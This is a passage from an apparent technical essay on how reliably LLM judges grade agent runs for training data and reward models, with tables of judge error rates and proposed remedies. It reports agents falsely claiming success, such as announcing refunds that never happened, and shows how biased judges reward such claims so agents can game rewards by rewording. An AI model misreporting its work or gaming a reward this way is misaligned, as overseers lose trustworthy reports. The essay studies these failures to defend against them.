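|---|---|
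| None | 40.9 |
| Retrieved, instructions shuffled | 41.4 |
| Retrieved, correctly paired | 42.2 |

Demonstrations with shuffled instructions still helped slightly, and pairing each trajectory with its own instruction added only 0.8 points. But the shuffled instructions weren't completely wrong, because each prompt contains three demonstrations and a random shuffle would leave about one trajectory in three with its own instruction. All three instructions also resemble the test question, and therefore one another. Correctly paired demonstrations scored only 1.3 points higher than no demonstrations, so the experiment couldn't have shown a large effect.

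The two results are consistent if demonstrations partly teach an agent how to operate its tools, which doesn't depend on the label. AgentHER's tests also suggest this. The rest of what demonstrations teach is which actions achieve which goal, and a wrong label teaches that incorrectly.

A run with a wrong label can still teach an agent how to operate an interface, but that doesn't help a reward model, which learns from each pair only whether the run matches the goal. The BAGEL experiments did not train a reward model, so they probably understate how much the same label errors would harm one.

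### How often judges accept failed runs

Pipelines usually come with some evidence that their judge is good. For example, Sun and colleagues report that the OS-Genesis judge's scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.81 for phones and 0.80 for websites. A rank correlation measures whether the judge and the annotators put runs in the same order, so it can be high even when the judge is too generous to all failures. Suppose people give 400 runs a score of 1 and 600 runs a 5, and the judge gives the 400 a 3 and agrees on the rest. The rank correlation is still perfect, but if runs are sampled for training in proportion to their scores, the bad runs' share of the samples rises from 12% to 29%.

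Independent tests since 2025 have measured how often judges are wrong. Lù and colleagues ran NNetNav's judge with Llama 3.3 70B, a slightly newer model than the one NNetNav used. The judge accepted 82.4% of the successful runs, but its precision, the share of accepted runs that were successful, was only 52.5%. None of the twelve judges they tested had a precision above 70%.

Precision depends on how many runs succeed, so 52.5% doesn't mean that nearly half of NNetNav's training data is wrong. A labeler writes each instruction to fit its run, so far more pairs are correct before judging than when an agent attempts a hard task. The false-positive rate, the share of failed runs that a judge accepts, carries over better to relabeled data. Lù and colleagues don't report it, but on the three benchmarks for which they give human success rates, people judged roughly 27% of runs successful, which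 implies that NNetNav's judge accepted about 28% of the failures. In the example with 1,000 pairs, such a judge would leave about 8% of the accepted data wrong, provided that the labeler's mistakes are no harder to spot than an agent's failures.

The table compares this estimate with later results. The figures from Sun and colleagues are derived from the shares of failures caught in their OSReward benchmark.

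| Judge | Tested by | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| NNetNav's judge, Llama 3.3 70B | Lù and colleagues | about 28% (estimate) |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | Rosset and colleagues | at least 45% |
| Online-Mind2Web's judge, o4-mini | Rosset and colleagues | at least 22% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | Rosset and colleagues | 1–8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | Sun and colleagues | 40%; 86% of hard cases |
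| Claude Opus 4.8 | Sun and colleagues | 11%; 30% of hard cases |

Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier themselves and ran it on a newer model than the two judges they compared it with, so its design alone may not explain its lead. They also developed it over 32 experiments, measuring each version against human labels, so it may perform worse on new kinds of runs than their results suggest.

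A judge's error rate depends on the agent it evaluates, because some failures are more convincing than others. The untrained Llama that NNetNav started from scored 4.4% on WebVoyager's benchmark, with GPT-4V as the judge. If WebVoyager's judge accepted 45% of every agent's failures, even an agent that never succeeded would score 45%. A weak agent fails in obvious ways, for example by clicking the same button until it runs out of steps, while a stronger one reaches a plausible page and reports success. A judge that works well on the current agent's data may therefore become less accurate as the agent improves.

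Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested judges on these convincing failures. The runs came from τ²-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests and a program compares the final database with the correct one. In the airline and retail tasks, 45% and 47% of the failed runs ended with the agent claiming success, for example by announcing a refund that the database didn't contain. Advani gave five judge models a mixture of such runs and real successes, under five different prompts. None got an AUROC above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing. These weren't web-browsing tasks, and the newest judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

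### Random and systematic mistakes

Whether such mistakes ruin a reward depends on whether they follow a pattern. Let p be the probability that a run fulfils its goal. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a share a of successes and wrongly accepts a share b of failures. The probability that it accepts the run is

$$(1-a)\,p+b\,(1-p)\;=\;b+(1-a-b)\,p$$

A reward model trained on enough of the judge's verdicts learns this quantity instead of p. If a and b are the same for every run and add up to less than one, the quantity still rises with p, so better runs still score higher. But the scores are closer together. With a at 10% and b at 30%, a certain success scores 0.9 and a certain failure scores 0.3. More data helps because random mistakes average out.

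The ranking can break down when b depends on something other than success. Advani found that judges' completion scores were 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the run contained confident claims of success, whatever the outcome. Suppose a judge with this habit accepts runs for "Put the cheapest blue mug in the cart" at the following rates:

| | Agent ends with "Done" | Agent ends with "I've successfully added the blue mug" |
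|---|---|---|
| Blue mug in the cart | 65% | 95% |
| White mug in the cart | 45% | 75% |

A reward model trained on these verdicts will score a failed run that claims success above a successful run that reports its result modestly. With 100 examples of each, the model would rank the two correctly by chance about 6% of the time. With 10,000 examples of each, the ranking would practically always be wrong, because more data only makes the model match the judge's bias more closely.

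Reinforcement learning then makes the problem worse. In this example, an agent gains 20 points of expected reward by choosing the right color and 30 points by changing its last sentence. Changing the sentence is also much easier to learn.

Evidence from computer-use agents suggests that real judges make systematic mistakes. Sun and colleagues evaluated 27 judge models on OSReward and found that the judges all rejected good runs far less often than they accepted runs in which the agent falsely declared success. The judges also relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. On the hard cases, the average judge was right 52% of the time. The OS-Genesis judge, which sees only the last three screenshots, is vulnerable to the same bias toward accepting failed runs.

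A labeler's mistakes can follow a pattern. If it always takes a product's color from the search term, a reward model trained on its instruction-trajectory pairs would learn to count a search for "blue" as success, even when the agent picks a product of another color.

### Which remedies work

A second judge helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first judge's. In the 1,000-pair example, the first judge leaves 720 right pairs and 60 wrong ones, an error rate of 7.7%. A second, independent judge with the same acceptance rates would leave 648 right and 18 wrong, an error rate of 2.7%. If it instead accepts 80% of the wrong pairs that the first accepted, 48 wrong pairs remain and the error rate is 6.9%. That is only slightly better than with one judge, and the second judge still rejects 72 right pairs.

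AgentHER takes its second judge from a different company to give some independence, and the same approach roughly halved the error rate in Ding's check. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The judges that Advani tested came from four companies, and false claims of success easily misled all of them. The 27 judges in OSReward were lenient too.

Changing what the judge reads may matter more. Lù and colleagues also gave Llama 3.3 70B a simpler task than NNetNav's. It read the agent's actions and reasoning with the text of the final page, without summaries, and answered directly whether the run had succeeded. Precision rose from 52.5% to 67.7%, while the share of successes accepted fell only from 82.4% to 79.0%. By the same estimate as before, the share of failures accepted fell from about 28% to 14%. Because the model was the same, the gain came from the changed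 input and question. But more input doesn't always help. A GPT-4o mini judge was slightly less precise with both the final screenshot and the page text (62.1%) than with the screenshot alone (64.5%).

Rosset and colleagues recommend writing the criteria for success before the judge sees the run. When a single model call wrote the criteria and judged the run, the model made up criteria that suited what the agent had done. Their verifier writes its criteria from the task alone, then finds the screenshots relevant to each one. It scores the run both with and without the screenshots, to expose claims that only the agent's text supports, and checks separately for side effects.

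Relabeling undermines the first part of this design, because the labeler has already fitted the task to the run. If the agent bought a mug that cost more than the others, and the labeler left out the word "cheapest" for that reason, no criterion will cover price. This does no harm if the new instruction is true. If the labeler wrongly calls the mug blue, criteria written from its instruction will require a blue mug, and a judge that looks at the cart can catch the error.

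Re-execution can expose mistakes that are hard to see in a record. If a developer replays NNetNav's rewritten actions from the starting page, the site will show a different page wherever a new action doesn't match the recorded response. If a second agent carries out "Put a white mug in the cart" and the two final states differ by a newsletter subscription, the original run had a side effect. Re-execution needs software that the developer can reset, and it doesn't expose chance outcomes. New attempts made slightly worse training data than the original runs in NNetNav's small comparison, so it may be best to use the second run as a check and train on the first.

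State checks offer the largest measured improvement. *ARE* (2025), a platform for building agent environments, compared two ways of using Llama 3.3 70B to grade 450 human-labeled runs. When the model just read the agent's actions and the criteria, its precision was 0.53 and it accepted 83% of the successes. Lù and colleagues measured almost the same results for NNetNav's judge, which used the same model. When the platform's verifier used the model within a set of structured checks, precision rose to 0.99 and the verifier accepted 95% of the successes. ARE's tasks come with their criteria already written, but a run on a live shop doesn't.

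Advani's results also suggest that independent checks change how agents fail. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where a simulated customer can operate the device and see whether the problem is fixed, only 3% of failures ended in a false claim of success. The cause is uncertain because telecom is a single domain and differs from the others in more than this check.

Checks also make systematic mistakes, usually by being too strict. In Lù and colleagues' data, the benchmarks' own rules accepted only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. One WebArena rule requires the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejects a full sentence that contains it. The strictness also affects some agents more than others. On WebArena, the rules scored an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL above one based on GPT-4o (29.5% against 25.6%), while the experts put GPT-4o ahead by nine points.

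A wrongly rejected run is only lost data when the check filters demonstrations, but when the check's labels train a reward model, the run becomes an example of failure and the model learns to prefer terse answers. AgentHER and similar pipelines are also affected by these mistakes, because they relabel runs that a benchmark marked as failures, and some of those runs had done what the original instruction asked.

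Another option is a small model trained on checked outcomes. Advani trained simple classifiers on word counts from τ²-bench runs, using the database to label the runs, and reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that weren't in the training data. The classifiers did much better than the prompted judges and took about a millisecond per verdict. Such a classifier would make a poor reward, though, because an agent could raise its score just by changing its wording. Advani proposes using these classifiers to flag runs for human review.

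Judges may be good enough for training despite their errors. *SeekJudge* (2026) divides the judging among several agents that run on one nine-billion-parameter model. It reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning with this reward did at least as well on later tests as agents trained with the benchmarks' rules. Its developers believe it is the first model-based reward to do so. A lenient judge may do this well partly because such rules have the opposite fault, the strictness that Lù and colleagues found.
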